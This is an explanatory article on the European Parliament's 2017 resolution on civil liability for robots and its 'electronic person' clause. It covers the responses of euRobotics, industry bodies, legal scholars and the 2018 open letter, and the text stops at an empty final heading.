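# euRobotics, the robotics community and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal on "electronic persons"

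## What did the European Parliament propose in 2017, and what is an "electronic person"?

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil liability for robots, the law that decides who must compensate people when a machine injures them or damages their property. It asked the European Commission, which normally has the sole right to propose EU legislation, to examine a list of possible solutions and then draft a directive. The list ended with an unusual suggestion that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", each responsible for making good the damage it causes.

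The idea of an "electronic person" takes up a single clause, paragraph 59(f), in a text of 68 paragraphs. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, had steered the text through the Legal Affairs Committee. The text also covers drones, surgical robots and care of the elderly, and includes a request for more money for SPARC, the research partnership between the Commission and euRobotics. euRobotics is the Brussels-registered association of European robotics companies, research bodies and other stakeholders. Its members build robots, so who pays for the damage robots cause matters to them directly.

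### Legal personality

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings have it because they are human, and lawyers call them natural persons. Companies and many other bodies, known as legal persons, have it because the law grants it to them. Not all persons have the same rights and duties. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and be sued, but it can't marry or vote.

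Legal personality affects who pays for damage. Suppose a baker runs her shop through a limited company and a fire in the shop destroys the neighbour's roof. The neighbour claims against the company, and if the company owns too little, he usually cannot claim the baker's own house. This arrangement doesn't depend on whether the company has feelings. On a functional view, legal personality is a tool for organising assets, insurance and liability, and it implies nothing about what its holder is.

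The European Parliament accepted in a recital of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) that a robot cannot itself be liable to third parties under existing law. Recitals are the "whereas" clauses that give the reasons for an EU text. A victim therefore has to find a person who is liable for the harm.

### Why learning robots seemed to strain the law

The Parliament worried that it might sometimes be impossible to find a person responsible for harm caused by a robot, and it set out its argument in recitals AA to AI. Members defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control, and added that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature". They argued in recital AB that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool in someone's hands. Existing rules work where the victim can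 trace the harm to a specific manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience is partly unpredictable, even to its maker. The Parliament therefore concluded in recital AF that the traditional rules would fail to identify who must pay compensation. Recital AG extends the point to contracts, since a machine might choose its own counterparty and negotiate the terms.

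The EU already had a law, the Product Liability Directive of 1985, that makes a producer liable for a defective product whether or not the producer was careless. In recital AH, the Parliament said this might not be enough, because the directive covers only a robot's manufacturing defects and the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If a robot works properly when it leaves the factory but later learns to do something dangerous in someone's kitchen, it is hard to say what the defect is, and harder for the victim to prove it.

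The second reason is better than the first. The directive tests whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, which covers bad design as well as bad manufacture, and a robot that can teach itself to hurt people might well fail that test. The burden of proof is a real obstacle, though, when the evidence is inside a learning system. Members also weakened the argument for a gap by acknowledging in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be *strictly* liable for what a robot does. Strict liability requires proof of damage and its cause, but not of fault, so an owner can be liable even for harm they couldn't have foreseen. Wherever national law imposes strict liability on owners, most of the gap closes.

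The Parliament's committees disagreed about how much needed to change. Their opinions are included in Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The Internal Market Committee thought that existing practice among operators, manufacturers and insurers might be adequate for autonomous vehicles. The Transport Committee wanted the liability rules adjusted for vehicles that drive without human monitoring, but left as they were for vehicles with a driver still in charge.

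### From working group to plenary vote

On 20 January 2015, the Legal Affairs Committee decided to set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence that included members from three other committees. According to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a European Parliament study for the committee, the group delivered a draft report on 31 May 2016. Amendments and opinions from other committees followed, and on 12 January 2017 the Legal Affairs Committee approved the revised text by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

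The 2016 draft would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage. Silicon Republic (2017) was still quoting that phrase on the day of the committee vote, but the text that Delvaux tabled for the plenary dropped the mention of rights. It refers instead to robots having the "status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may ...", and the plenary did not change this wording.

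That made the proposal look more modest, and it probably was. But a robot could not pay anyone if it owned nothing. To do what paragraph 59(f) describes, it would need at least the capacity to hold assets and to be sued, and the capacity to hold assets is a right in the ordinary legal sense. The clause also ends with a second possibility, "possibly applying electronic personality" where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. A robot that made contracts in its own name would presumably acquire claims under them as well as debts. So the final wording limits the purpose of the status more clearly than it limits the rights and duties that would come with it.

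The European Parliament passed the resolution as a whole by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the roll-call record in *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of its official minutes. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the same figures. The Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), its official summary of the procedure, instead gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, as does Parltrack, a site that republishes parliamentary data. Those figures are from a separate vote on a few words of recital AD, which correspond to "strictly" in English. Whoever wrote the summary most likely copied the wrong line.

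The same minutes record a closer vote, on two identical amendments that would have deleted paragraph 59(f). One came from a group of more than 38 members and the other from the Eurosceptic EFDD group. They failed by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions, so a switch by fifteen members would have removed the electronic person from the text. The vote did not split along left–right lines. Nearly all the Greens voted for deletion, along with most liberals and most of the conservative ECR group. Most Socialists, including Delvaux, voted to keep the clause. The centre-right EPP divided, with roughly 65 members for deletion and just over 100 against. Most of the EFDD members present voted against their own group's amendment.

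The plenary deleted the report's call for debate on a general basic income and a recital about taxing the work of robots. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics*, Delvaux was disappointed that what she called a "coalition of the right" had refused an open debate.

The Parliament acted under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a majority of its members to request a proposal from the Commission. The request itself did not make law. The Commission can refuse such a request but, as EU Reporter noted, must give its reasons. It later sent a formal response.

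### The options in paragraphs 53 to 59

The European Parliament first set out two possible bases for liability and left the Commission to evaluate them. Under strict liability, the victim would have to show only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. A risk management approach would hold liable the person best able to minimise a risk and deal with its effects, whether or not that person was negligent. This might be the manufacturer if the robot depends on remote software updates, or a hospital if the hospital configures and supervises the robot itself.

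Paragraph 56 concerns how to divide liability among the people responsible. Their liability should be proportional to the instructions they gave the robot and to its degree of autonomy, and the longer the training, the greater the trainer's share. Members also warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills that the robot acquires by learning alone. That distinction is sensible, but the paragraph doesn't specify who is liable for self-taught behaviour, which was the reason for doubting the old rules. It does rule out holding the robot itself responsible for the time being, with the words "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". The liberal group obtained a separate vote on "at least at the present stage", and the plenary kept the phrase. Without it, paragraph 56 would have contradicted paragraph 59(f) outright.

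The rest of the list is mostly about money. Paragraph 57 presents compulsory insurance as a possible solution, on the model of car insurance, with the difference that a motor policy covers human acts and failures while a robot policy would have to take in everyone in the chain, from producer to user. Under paragraph 58 a fund would pay where no insurance existed. In paragraph 59 the Parliament then asked the Commission to consider the implications of "all possible legal solutions", among them:

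- compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, at the expense of producers or owners (a);
- a compensation fund with a wider purpose than covering uninsured damage (b);
- limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a fund or jointly takes out insurance (c);
- either one general fund for all smart autonomous robots or a fund for each category, with a single fee or periodic payments (d);
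- an individual number for each robot in an EU register, where anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits of liability for property damage (e);
- electronic personality (f).

Options (b) to (e) already come close to creating a company without shareholders. Together they provide a registration number, a fund linked to it, and a limit on what the people who paid in can lose. Option (f) would also make the robot the legal owner of that money and a defendant the victim could name.

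Clause (f) also had a weaker standing than the insurance options. In paragraph 65, the Parliament formally requested a directive that followed the recommendations in the resolution's annex. The annex includes an obligatory insurance scheme and a supplementary fund, but nothing about electronic persons. Members wanted the Commission only to study that idea.

### An invented example: 500,000 euros of damage

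An invented case shows how the options differ. A care robot helps an elderly man out of the bath, and over several months it has adapted its grip to him. One morning it drops him, and a court puts his losses at 500,000 euros. All the figures are also invented, and any insurance policy or fund in the table is assumed to be large enough to cover the full sum.

| Arrangement | Who pays | The man receives | He bears |
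|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability, defect proved | Manufacturer | €500,000 | €0 |
| Product liability, defect not proved | Nobody under the directive | €0 | €500,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, policy in force | Insurer | €500,000 | €0 |
| Compulsory insurance, no policy in force | Compensation fund | €500,000 | €0 |
| Electronic person with €100,000, no further recourse | The robot's assets | €100,000 | €400,000 |
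| Electronic person with €100,000, full recourse | The robot's assets, then manufacturer or owner for €400,000 | €500,000 | €0 |

If he can't prove a defect, he may still have a claim under national law against whoever operates the robot, so the outcome in the second row is not always final. With insurance, he doesn't need to win that argument. The manufacturer and owner have already paid through premiums or contributions, and under option (c) they might owe nothing more.

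The outcome in the last two rows depends on whether the man has recourse against the manufacturer or owner. If he doesn't, the electronic person works like the baker's company and protects the people behind the robot at his expense. With recourse, he can recover everything, but only if some rule makes the manufacturer or owner liable for the remaining 400,000 euros. If that rule requires proof of a defect, he is in the same position as in the first two rows for four fifths of his loss. Under strict liability, he could have claimed the whole amount from the owner without the robot being made a person. The electronic person does give him a quick and certain first payment of 100,000 euros, though a fund could do the same. Because robots earn no wages, a manufacturer or owner would have had to supply that money.

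Paragraph 52 complicates the row without recourse. For harm other than property damage, the European Parliament wanted no restriction on the type or extent of damages merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. A statutory cap of 100,000 euros on damages for the man's injuries would conflict with that. If there were no cap but the electronic person had only 100,000 euros, the court could award him the full 500,000 euros, but he would collect only a fifth of it. Paragraph 59(f) sets no minimum sum that an electronic person must hold and does not specify whether the manufacturer and owner also remain liable.

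## What did euRobotics, its members and other robotics bodies say about the resolution?

Most of the robotics bodies that commented on electronic persons in 2016 and 2017 thought the idea unnecessary or premature. But it had already appeared in a 2012 document from an EU-funded project called euRobotics. The association that now has that name does not seem to have published its own position on paragraph 59(f), but a lawyer in its expert group on ethics and law thought one version of the idea deserved discussion.

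### What euRobotics is and what it stood to gain

In 2010 the industry network EUROP and the academic network EURON came together in the euRobotics project. *Make Way for the Robots!* (Rommetveit, van Dijk and Gunnarsdóttir, 2019) traces how this collaboration grew into a partnership with the Commission. The euRobotics association is legally separate from the project, though some people worked in both.

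euRobotics had a stake in the resolution because the European Parliament asked in paragraph 7 for more SPARC funding. Its own experts described SPARC as the world's biggest non-military funding programme for robotics, so even a small percentage increase would have mattered to the association's members.

They also had an interest in clear law. An industry representative told Rommetveit and colleagues at a workshop that Europe was competing with Korea and Japan, and that someone therefore had to investigate the legal and ethical issues holding robots back. The association and Bristol Robotics Laboratory also organised a public debate in 2015 at which Delvaux spoke, as Robohub's *Major debate on robots society sets scene for ERW2015 European Robotics Week* (2015) reported. None of this shows what the association thought of electronic persons, since it could want the SPARC money and common European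 rules but still dislike the clause that proposed them.

### The 2012 green paper

On 31 December 2012 the euRobotics project completed a "suggestion for a green paper" on robot law. The European Commission publishes green papers to open a consultation, but this suggestion had no official standing. Christophe Leroux of the CEA, a French public research body, coordinated the work. The University of Würzburg's centre for robot law helped to draft it, according to the university's *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013). Rommetveit and colleagues call the main authors industry representatives, but that description fits neither Leroux nor the Würzburg lawyers.

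The paper linked liability to what a robot most resembles as it becomes more capable. While a robot does only what its producer determined, the producer is the obvious defendant. If it can move about freely and escapes from its owner's premises, a court might treat it like an animal, whose keeper is liable. A robot that learns and makes decisions might be more like a child, whose guardians must pay if they supervised it badly. Rommetveit and colleagues point out that these comparisons draw attention to owners and guardians and away from producers. The comparison with a child also disadvantages victims, because a guardian who supervised properly owes them nothing.

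The paper went further and suggested "a special legal category" for robots, under which a robot could be directly liable for damage. The French lawyer Alain Bensoussan explained the mechanism in Lexing's 2015 article *Eurobotics*. Each robot would become an electronic person when it was entered in a public register, like the one for companies. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up its owner, abilities, dangers and assets. To qualify, the robot would need a minimum sum of money to pay for any damage, and the amount would depend on its risks, its degree of autonomy and where it worked. The status would combine the legal responsibilities of users, sellers and producers.

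Accounts differ on how firmly the green paper proposed electronic personhood. Rommetveit and colleagues read it as proposing the idea, and they quote a passage that calls a strict separation of man and machine "no longer acceptable". But they also note that the green paper called the idea speculative. Bensoussan's summary is more conditional: new concepts such as electronic personality could solve the liability problem, and other approaches were possible and "perhaps even necessary". Lawmakers would first have to settle when a robot's personality begins and ends, what rights and duties it has, and who runs the register. Bensoussan had been arguing for robot personality for almost three years, so he had no reason to make the green paper sound more hesitant than it was.

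Leroux also co-wrote a related conference paper, *Issues of privacy and electronic personhood in robotics* (Gunther, Loffler and colleagues, 2012). According to its abstract, the paper evaluates the actions of software agents in law and introduces the concept of electronic personhood. The abstract contains no recommendation. Together, the 2012 documents show that a group of lawyers and engineers favoured electronic personhood enough to work out how it might operate, but did not ask the EU to legislate.

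Their design was close to what the Parliament listed five years later. Paragraph 59(e) has the same public register, with each robot backed by a fund, and the green paper's proposal was also meant for robots that take decisions or deal with other people. Rommetveit and colleagues find elements of the green paper in the resolution, although the borrowing they describe most directly concerns copyright in works that robots produce. Delvaux's committee also had other advisers. In *Regulating Robotics*, an analysis the committee requested, Bertolini and Palmerini (2014) drew on RoboLaw, an EU-funded legal project that started from fundamental rights and treated them as limits on what robots should do.

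### The association's own position

The best evidence of euRobotics' view as an association is one sentence in the abstract of *Ethical, legal and socio-economic topics in Europe* (Röhricht, 2017), a chapter in a yearbook on service robots. Röhricht wrote that the response to the resolution had been mixed, and that euRobotics had "formulated concerns" in cooperation with Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for manufacturing technology. The abstract doesn't list the concerns. They may have included electronic persons. They may also have included the register, compulsory insurance or the vague definition of a robot, all of which other robotics bodies were criticising at the time.

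euRobotics issues statements in its own name. The *Vienna Statement* (2026), for example, sets out its community's position on three questions about the future of European robotics. No comparable document on paragraph 59(f) seems to be publicly available.

Renaud Champion discussed liability for robots at a French parliamentary hearing in late 2015, before the resolution existed. He spoke both as a director of euRobotics and for the robotics group of SYMOP, the French trade body for makers of production machinery. According to the Sénat's record, he feared that nobody would buy a robot if its user faced unlimited liability for the damage it caused. He asked whether designers should fit robots with a "black box" to help trace responsibility, and whether an independent committee should certify them before sale. He also urged care with the word "autonomy", because he thought no existing system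 was autonomous.

He was tentative about legal personality. He said some writers were considering a new area of law based on the robot's legal personality. He added that this need not mean defining the robot as a subject of law, and that one could look for similarities with company law instead. He asked why robot personality could not come close to that. The comparison is odd, because a company is itself a subject of law. Perhaps he meant that a robot could have its own assets and insurance without any wider rights. He was asking a question at a hearing and made no proposal on behalf of euRobotics.

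### The topics group's paper and the Edinburgh workshops

The association's ELS topics group, which covers ethical, legal and socio-economic issues, responded directly to the resolution. The group had been reorganising itself, and at a workshop in March 2016 it discussed engaging more with policy and politics, according to euRobotics' *Workshops ERF 2016* (2016). In 2017 it produced a position paper and presented and discussed it at the European Robotics Forum in Edinburgh on 22 and 23 March, five weeks after the plenary vote.

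The philosopher Vincent Müller, who chaired the group, organised three workshops there. Two dealt with ethics and jobs, and the third with whether Europe needed new laws for robots. According to the programme in euRobotics' *Workshops ERF 2017* (2017), Mihalis Kritikos, a policy analyst at the Parliament's research service, had twenty minutes on the Delvaux report. Champion had five minutes on SYMOP's white paper on robot law. Andrea Bertolini, a private law scholar at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa and co-author of the 2014 analysis for Delvaux's committee, had ten minutes on the legal part of the group's position paper. The panel afterwards included two Commission officials and a former secretary general of euRobotics.

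Champion and Bensoussan had coordinated the SYMOP white paper, published in October 2016. Both had shown an interest in legal personality for robots, and Bensoussan had campaigned for it, but it isn't among the white paper's seven recommendations. These are more practical, and include black boxes, certification, compulsory insurance and case-by-case legislation. SYMOP seems to have been divided over insurance. In the preface, Bruno Bonnell, the president of its robotics group, complained that some members of the European Parliament wanted to impose compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which he thought would stifle innovation.

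It is harder to say whose opinion Bertolini's legal paper expressed, but its argument about personhood is best treated as his own. The topics group counts the position paper as its own and says "we published" it, but the Edinburgh programme names Bertolini as the author of the legal part. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Dr. Bertolini presents a position paper* (2017) also announced it under his name, and he was the only author credited when the text appeared in April as Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017). There is no sign that the group's members voted on the argument or that the association's board adopted it.

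### Bertolini's functional argument

Bertolini wanted lawyers to ask which existing rules apply to a robot, what incentives those rules create, and whether the incentives are desirable. He rejected the common argument that robots are so new that existing law cannot handle them, and so may one day need rights and liabilities of their own. He called this approach "ontological" because it starts from what robots are. The word "robot" covers machines that have very little in common, so the answers to his questions would differ between robots, and he thought a single body of robot law impossible.

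Bertolini's main worry about liability was that overlapping rules could apply to the same accident. Suppose a factory worker is guiding a robot arm when it crushes a colleague's hand. The colleague might blame the manufacturer under product liability rules or the worker under ordinary negligence law, and the manufacturer and worker could blame each other. Bertolini expected more such cases as people and machines worked together, and he expected the uncertainty to make new products harder to insure. He suggested separating the job of making products safe from that of compensating victims. For some classes of robot, the resolution's risk management approach would give the injured colleague one party to claim from, while a compensation fund or compulsory insurance might suit others better.

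He then applied the same method to personhood. He wrote that personhood has no reasonable basis in technology, philosophy or law as a claim about what robots are, but "might be open for discussion (in some cases)" as a legal tool like the personality of companies. He read paragraph 59(f) in this second way and called the Parliament's notion "purely functional". In his view, it was meant to make some devices easier to register, insure and manage, especially AI without a physical body.

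This is the functional view of personality, and under it lawyers don't have to argue about whether robots are conscious. But Bertolini's reading of the resolution is a little generous. In recital AC the European Parliament wrote that the autonomy of robots "raises the question of their nature" in the light of existing legal categories, which sounds much more like the approach he rejected. His favourite candidates also fall outside the resolution's definition of a smart robot. Paragraph 1 lists "at least a minor physical support" among the characteristics, which excludes software without a body. Bertolini wanted a wider definition that included such software.

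The larger difficulty is that he did not apply his own test to electronic personhood. He named no case in which it would create better incentives than the insurance, funds and single-payer rules he had already recommended. A possible case is a program that rents out storage space for twenty small firms and signs contracts all day. Customers would want to know whom they were dealing with and what money backed the contracts. But the firms could settle both questions by setting up an ordinary limited company to own the program, without any new kind of person. Unless someone can describe a case that a company can't handle, the functional argument supports little more than calling electronic personhood "open for discussion".

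### The trade bodies

The trade bodies were less interested in the theory. VDMA, the German engineering association that represents companies such as Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, was the first to react. It was commenting on the 2016 draft, which included a register, compulsory insurance and a new European agency. Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran VDMA's robotics and automation department, told Reuters that a legal framework with electronic persons could happen in 50 years (*Europe's robots to become 'electronic persons' under draft plan*, 2016). He also thought that the approach would be "very bureaucratic and would stunt the development of robotics" (Associations Now, *Robots Electronic Persons EU's Odd Proposal Gets Industry Pushback*, 2016).

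The International Federation of Robotics published its *IFR statement on the proposed EU-wide rules on robotics* on 15 February 2017, the day before the plenary vote. The Federation opposed a robot tax, a register and an agency, and argued that existing law already covered product liability and safety. It supported an ethical code if manufacturers and users helped to write it. The statement doesn't mention electronic persons or compulsory insurance. However, the Federation rejected "a separate category for robotics" in the rules on product liability and safety, which suggests that it would not have welcomed a new legal status.

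EUnited Robotics, a European association of robot manufacturers separate from euRobotics, was the only one of the three to reject the final version of the clause by name. Heney (2017) published its statement the day after the vote, in *European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*. EUnited accepted that self-driving cars might require a review of traffic liability, but thought the existing rules were "future-proof" for industrial robots. It expected that for the next ten to fifteen years no robot on the market would be so autonomous that its designers, makers or operators could not be held accountable, so an electronic person was "not deemed necessary". EUnited also complained that the Parliament had treated cars, toys, medical devices and software as one group, a complaint similar to Bertolini's.

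| | Electronic persons | Compulsory insurance | Register | European agency | Robot tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDMA | Perhaps in 50 years | Against the scheme as a whole | Against the scheme as a whole | Against the scheme as a whole | No separate comment |
| International Federation of Robotics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Against | Against | Against |
| EUnited Robotics | Unnecessary | Against | Against | Not mentioned | Against |
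| Bertolini | Open to discussion as a legal tool | One option among several | No clear view | In favour | Not mentioned |

The agreement among the trade bodies is a little less impressive because the Federation's secretariat had its address at VDMA in Frankfurt. None of them was speaking for euRobotics. They were thinking mainly of industrial robots, which usually work on sites where an insured employer is in charge. A care robot in a private bathroom is a harder case, and the trade bodies said little about who should pay for an accident there.

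Some of their arguments were weaker than their conclusions. The Federation objected to the register partly because it would support levying a robot tax, but the register in paragraph 59(e) is meant to show which fund covers a robot. EUnited didn't need a forecast about autonomy to reject electronic persons. Strict liability would have been a stronger reason, though an awkward one for a manufacturers' association to give, since its members might have ended up strictly liable.

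### Winfield's complaint

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, had spoken at the ethics workshop in Edinburgh. In May 2017 he published a short piece on Robohub, *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, which a newspaper or magazine had apparently asked for but not used. He thought it "a great shame" that most press coverage had led with personhood, because the Delvaux report had much else to recommend it.

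He most valued the proposed code of ethical conduct for robotics engineers, especially its demands for transparency and for a risk assessment in funding proposals. He pointed out that a British standard from 2016, BS 8611, already offered guidance on assessing ethical risks. He also wanted the European agency that the Federation had dismissed as bureaucratic overhead. He argued that people trust airliners partly because they know that regulators certify the aircraft and that someone investigates crashes, and that drones, driverless cars and care robots would need something similar.

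Winfield dealt with personhood in a few lines at the end. He could see why liability raised the question, but called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". The report's own code of conduct treated humans as the responsible agents, and he thought robots should remain artefacts. If he meant that nothing was wrong with the liability rules, his phrase goes too far, because it can be hard to prove a defect. It is fairer as a response to the worry that there would be no one to sue, since people design, sell and switch on the robot.

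## What did the 2018 open letter argue, and how well do its arguments hold?

In spring 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics signed an open letter urging the European Commission not to create electronic persons. They had good reason to think that victims could get compensation without the new status. But their legal arguments did not fully support their conclusion, and they left out the best objection to electronic persons, which is that the status could protect manufacturers and owners from claims.

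### Nevejans's study for the Parliament

Nathalie Nevejans, who wrote the letter, taught law at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of the CNRS, the French national research centre. She had also written *European civil law rules in robotics*, the European Parliament study that Delvaux's committee commissioned on its own draft. In the study, which she finished in October 2016, she called robot personality "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". The legal news service Out-Law pointed out that the Parliament kept the idea anyway.

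Nevejans pointed out that a company can act only through people. If a person also acts for the robot, she argued, making it an electronic person adds complexity and achieves nothing. If nobody does, a machine without consciousness or will would have to take part in legal life by itself, which she thought would be impossible for a long time to come. She also worried that robots might gain rights, so that an agricultural robot could demand leave or a care robot could ask for a salary before looking after anyone. She thought insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would serve victims far better.

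### Who signed

In early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI. Nevejans's call for signatures, *AI and Robotics* (2018), warned colleagues that the strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots. She had modelled her letter on one by Elon Musk and already had more than 100 names. *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), on the blog of RENFORCE, a law research centre at Utrecht University, says the letter was written in March. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) gives the date as 5 April.

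Gizmodo reported that the letter had 156 signatories from 14 countries by 11 April. Hansens's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* gives 162 for 13 April, and the Utrecht blog gives 257 by 8 June. These totals show that many specialists opposed the idea, but not what share of the profession did, because people chose whether to sign and supporters had no equivalent letter to sign. The signatories also included industry and political leaders, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

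Several prominent roboticists signed the letter. Gizmodo names Noel Sharkey of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics and Raja Chatila, a former president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, an international engineering body. TechSPARK names Sanja Dogramadzi of Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which had organised the 2015 public debate with euRobotics. Their signatures don't commit euRobotics. Organisations could also sign, as the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis did through its president, but the reports by Gizmodo and Hansens don't mention euRobotics.

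Not everyone who signed the letter necessarily accepted all its arguments. The Utrecht blogger, who signed after a seminar in May, had concluded that the Parliament should have drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously and after more thorough study, which is a milder complaint than the letter's.

### Is it impossible to prove liability?

UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reprints the full letter in translation. The signatories first welcomed the idea of EU rules for robotics and asked lawmakers to proceed without haste or bias. They then argued that the case for electronic persons in paragraph 59(f) depended on a false claim that liability for damage by self-learning robots would be impossible to prove. They attributed this claim to an overestimate of what the best robots could do, a shallow understanding of how robots learn, and a picture of robots shaped by science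 fiction and sensational news.

This was a fair description of the Parliament's reasoning in recital AF. But the signatories gave no example of an accident, a robot or a legal rule to support their reply. Their expertise gives the reply some weight, although they were judging the robots of 2018 and the Parliament was asking about a status "in the long run". Their argument depends on robots being less capable than people imagine, so it becomes weaker as robots improve.

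Nevejans had been more careful in her 2016 study. She accepted that the cause of damage might be harder to find if a robot learns by itself, and that lawyers might have to rethink whole chapters of civil liability law. This is consistent with the letter, which denies only that liability is impossible to prove. But the difficulty is enough to defeat many victims, including the man whom the care robot dropped. At the Utrecht seminar, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning suggested that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in what a robot does. Even with a list of the engineers, trainers and owners involved, though, the man would not know which of them had made a mistake, or whether any of them had.

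A better answer to the Parliament is that a robot can make its own decisions without being legally responsible for them, however sophisticated it is. Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert at Harvard who wasn't involved in the letter, told Gizmodo that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, yet nobody holds the cat legally responsible. Many legal systems make an animal's keeper pay for at least some of the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful, and strict liability would treat a robot's owner similarly. The signatories could therefore have accepted that learning robots are unpredictable and still rejected electronic persons.

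### Would a robot acquire human rights?

The signatories also argued that legal personality for robots was inappropriate whatever model the EU chose. They first considered giving robots the status of natural persons. Robots would then hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and the signatories thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

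James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that this argument was circular, because it amounts to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He accepted that robots' rights might conflict with people's, but added that all rights can conflict. Few of the signatories would have welcomed his view that future robots might deserve rights.

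The argument has a simpler weakness, which doesn't depend on any view about future robots. The law can grant some rights without granting the rest, as it does with companies. The European Convention system protects companies' possessions, but nobody infers that companies are entitled to dignity or citizenship. Delvaux told Leaders League in *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018) that electronic personality would work "a little bit like the legal personality of companies", and that a robot would always remain a machine.

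The objection fits the 2016 draft much better than the resolution. The draft mentioned rights for electronic persons, and Nevejans found an option in it for paying robots for their work. Paragraph 59 of the adopted text contains neither. The signatories seem to have objected to wording that the Parliament had already removed.

The Parliament did invite some of this confusion. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, a later paper on the governance of social robots, finds in paragraph 59(f) an implicit notion that robots have standing because they bear responsibility. The word "person" encourages that reading. Nevejans feared the word would blur the line between people and machines and demote humankind "to the rank of a machine". Calling companies persons doesn't seem to have done this, but some robots have faces or voices and companies don't, so the name might matter more for robots. The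 EU could have avoided the problem by choosing a less suggestive name.

### Companies, trusts and a new status

The second model was the legal person, such as a company. The signatories objected that a legal person has humans who represent and direct it, and that a robot does not.

This is hard to reconcile with their first argument, that it is always possible to find a human who is liable for a robot. If so, it should also be possible to find one who can represent it. The law could require the owner to appoint an administrator, who would receive claims and pay them from the robot's fund. People would also have to provide the money, and the register in paragraph 59(e) would have named them.

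Nevejans argued in her study that an electronic person is pointless because there is a person behind the robot. But a baker who owns a company is also the person behind it, and the company still protects her, so it is useful. An electronic person could protect a robot's owner in the same way, though it would not necessarily help anyone the robot harms.

The International Tin Council shows how an organisation with its own legal personality can leave its creditors unpaid. It was an organisation of states that tried to support the price of tin, and when the price collapsed in 1985, it could not pay its debts. The creditors tried to claim from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords ruled against them because their contracts were with the Council. A person injured by a robot with an empty fund could end up in the same position if the law gave no claim against anyone else. The injured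 person would have more reason to complain, because the creditors had chosen to deal with the Council.

Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, also criticises proposals modelled on the corporation, because they disregard problems with the legal personality of companies. This supports the signatories' conclusion but not their reason for it, since the problem of a legal person that can't pay arises even when many human beings are behind it.

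The signatories' third model was the trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. They objected that trusts are complex and need specialised skills, that a trust would not settle who is liable, and that it would still require a human trustee. Complexity is a poor reason on its own, because insurance and compensation funds also need specialists. The liability objection is much stronger, because even if a trustee kept 100,000 euros ready for accidents, another rule would have to decide when a victim is entitled to the money and who pays once it runs out. And if a human trustee can manage the money, the robot doesn't need to own it. This makes electronic personality unnecessary, but the signatories claimed more than that.

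Rejecting these three models also doesn't rule out a fourth. The Parliament had asked about a "specific legal status", which lawmakers could limit to the capacity to hold a fund and be sued. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, develop Bertolini's functional argument in this direction. They find nothing in the nature of today's robots that requires the law to treat them as subjects, but they think narrow forms of personality could be justified for particular applications if this is the best way to protect the interests the law is meant to serve. Setting aside assets in a robot's name would not imply that the robot has any moral status.

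That answers the human rights objection. It doesn't answer the worry that victims might go unpaid, because Bertolini and Episcopo say such a status could shield humans from the consequences of the robot's operations. A supporter would have to show that, for a particular kind of robot, this protection does more good than harm.

A new status would also need a legal basis. At the Utrecht seminar, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to grant robots personality. The treaty article on the internal market might one day provide that power, but a completely new regime of European civil law would be difficult to achieve. The signatories didn't mention this objection, though they could have used it against any of the models.

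### What the signatories wanted instead

The signatories asked the EU to encourage the robotics industry, make the protection of users and third parties central to the law, and create a workable framework for reliable innovation. They did not choose between strict liability, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, although the resolution they were criticising included all three.

Nevejans had gone into much more detail about liability in 2016. She argued that a buyer who used open-source software to program an application for a robot should in principle be liable for any damage the application caused. The designer or producer should be liable for an error in the robot's algorithm, and the owner or user for damage during use or while the robot was still learning. She also wanted to ban the phrase "robots' liability", because it implied that the robot itself might be liable. The letter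 may have omitted such details because the engineers, industry leaders and lawyers who signed it would not all have agreed to them. As a result, the Commission learned what the signatories opposed but very little about who they thought should pay.

### Delvaux's reply

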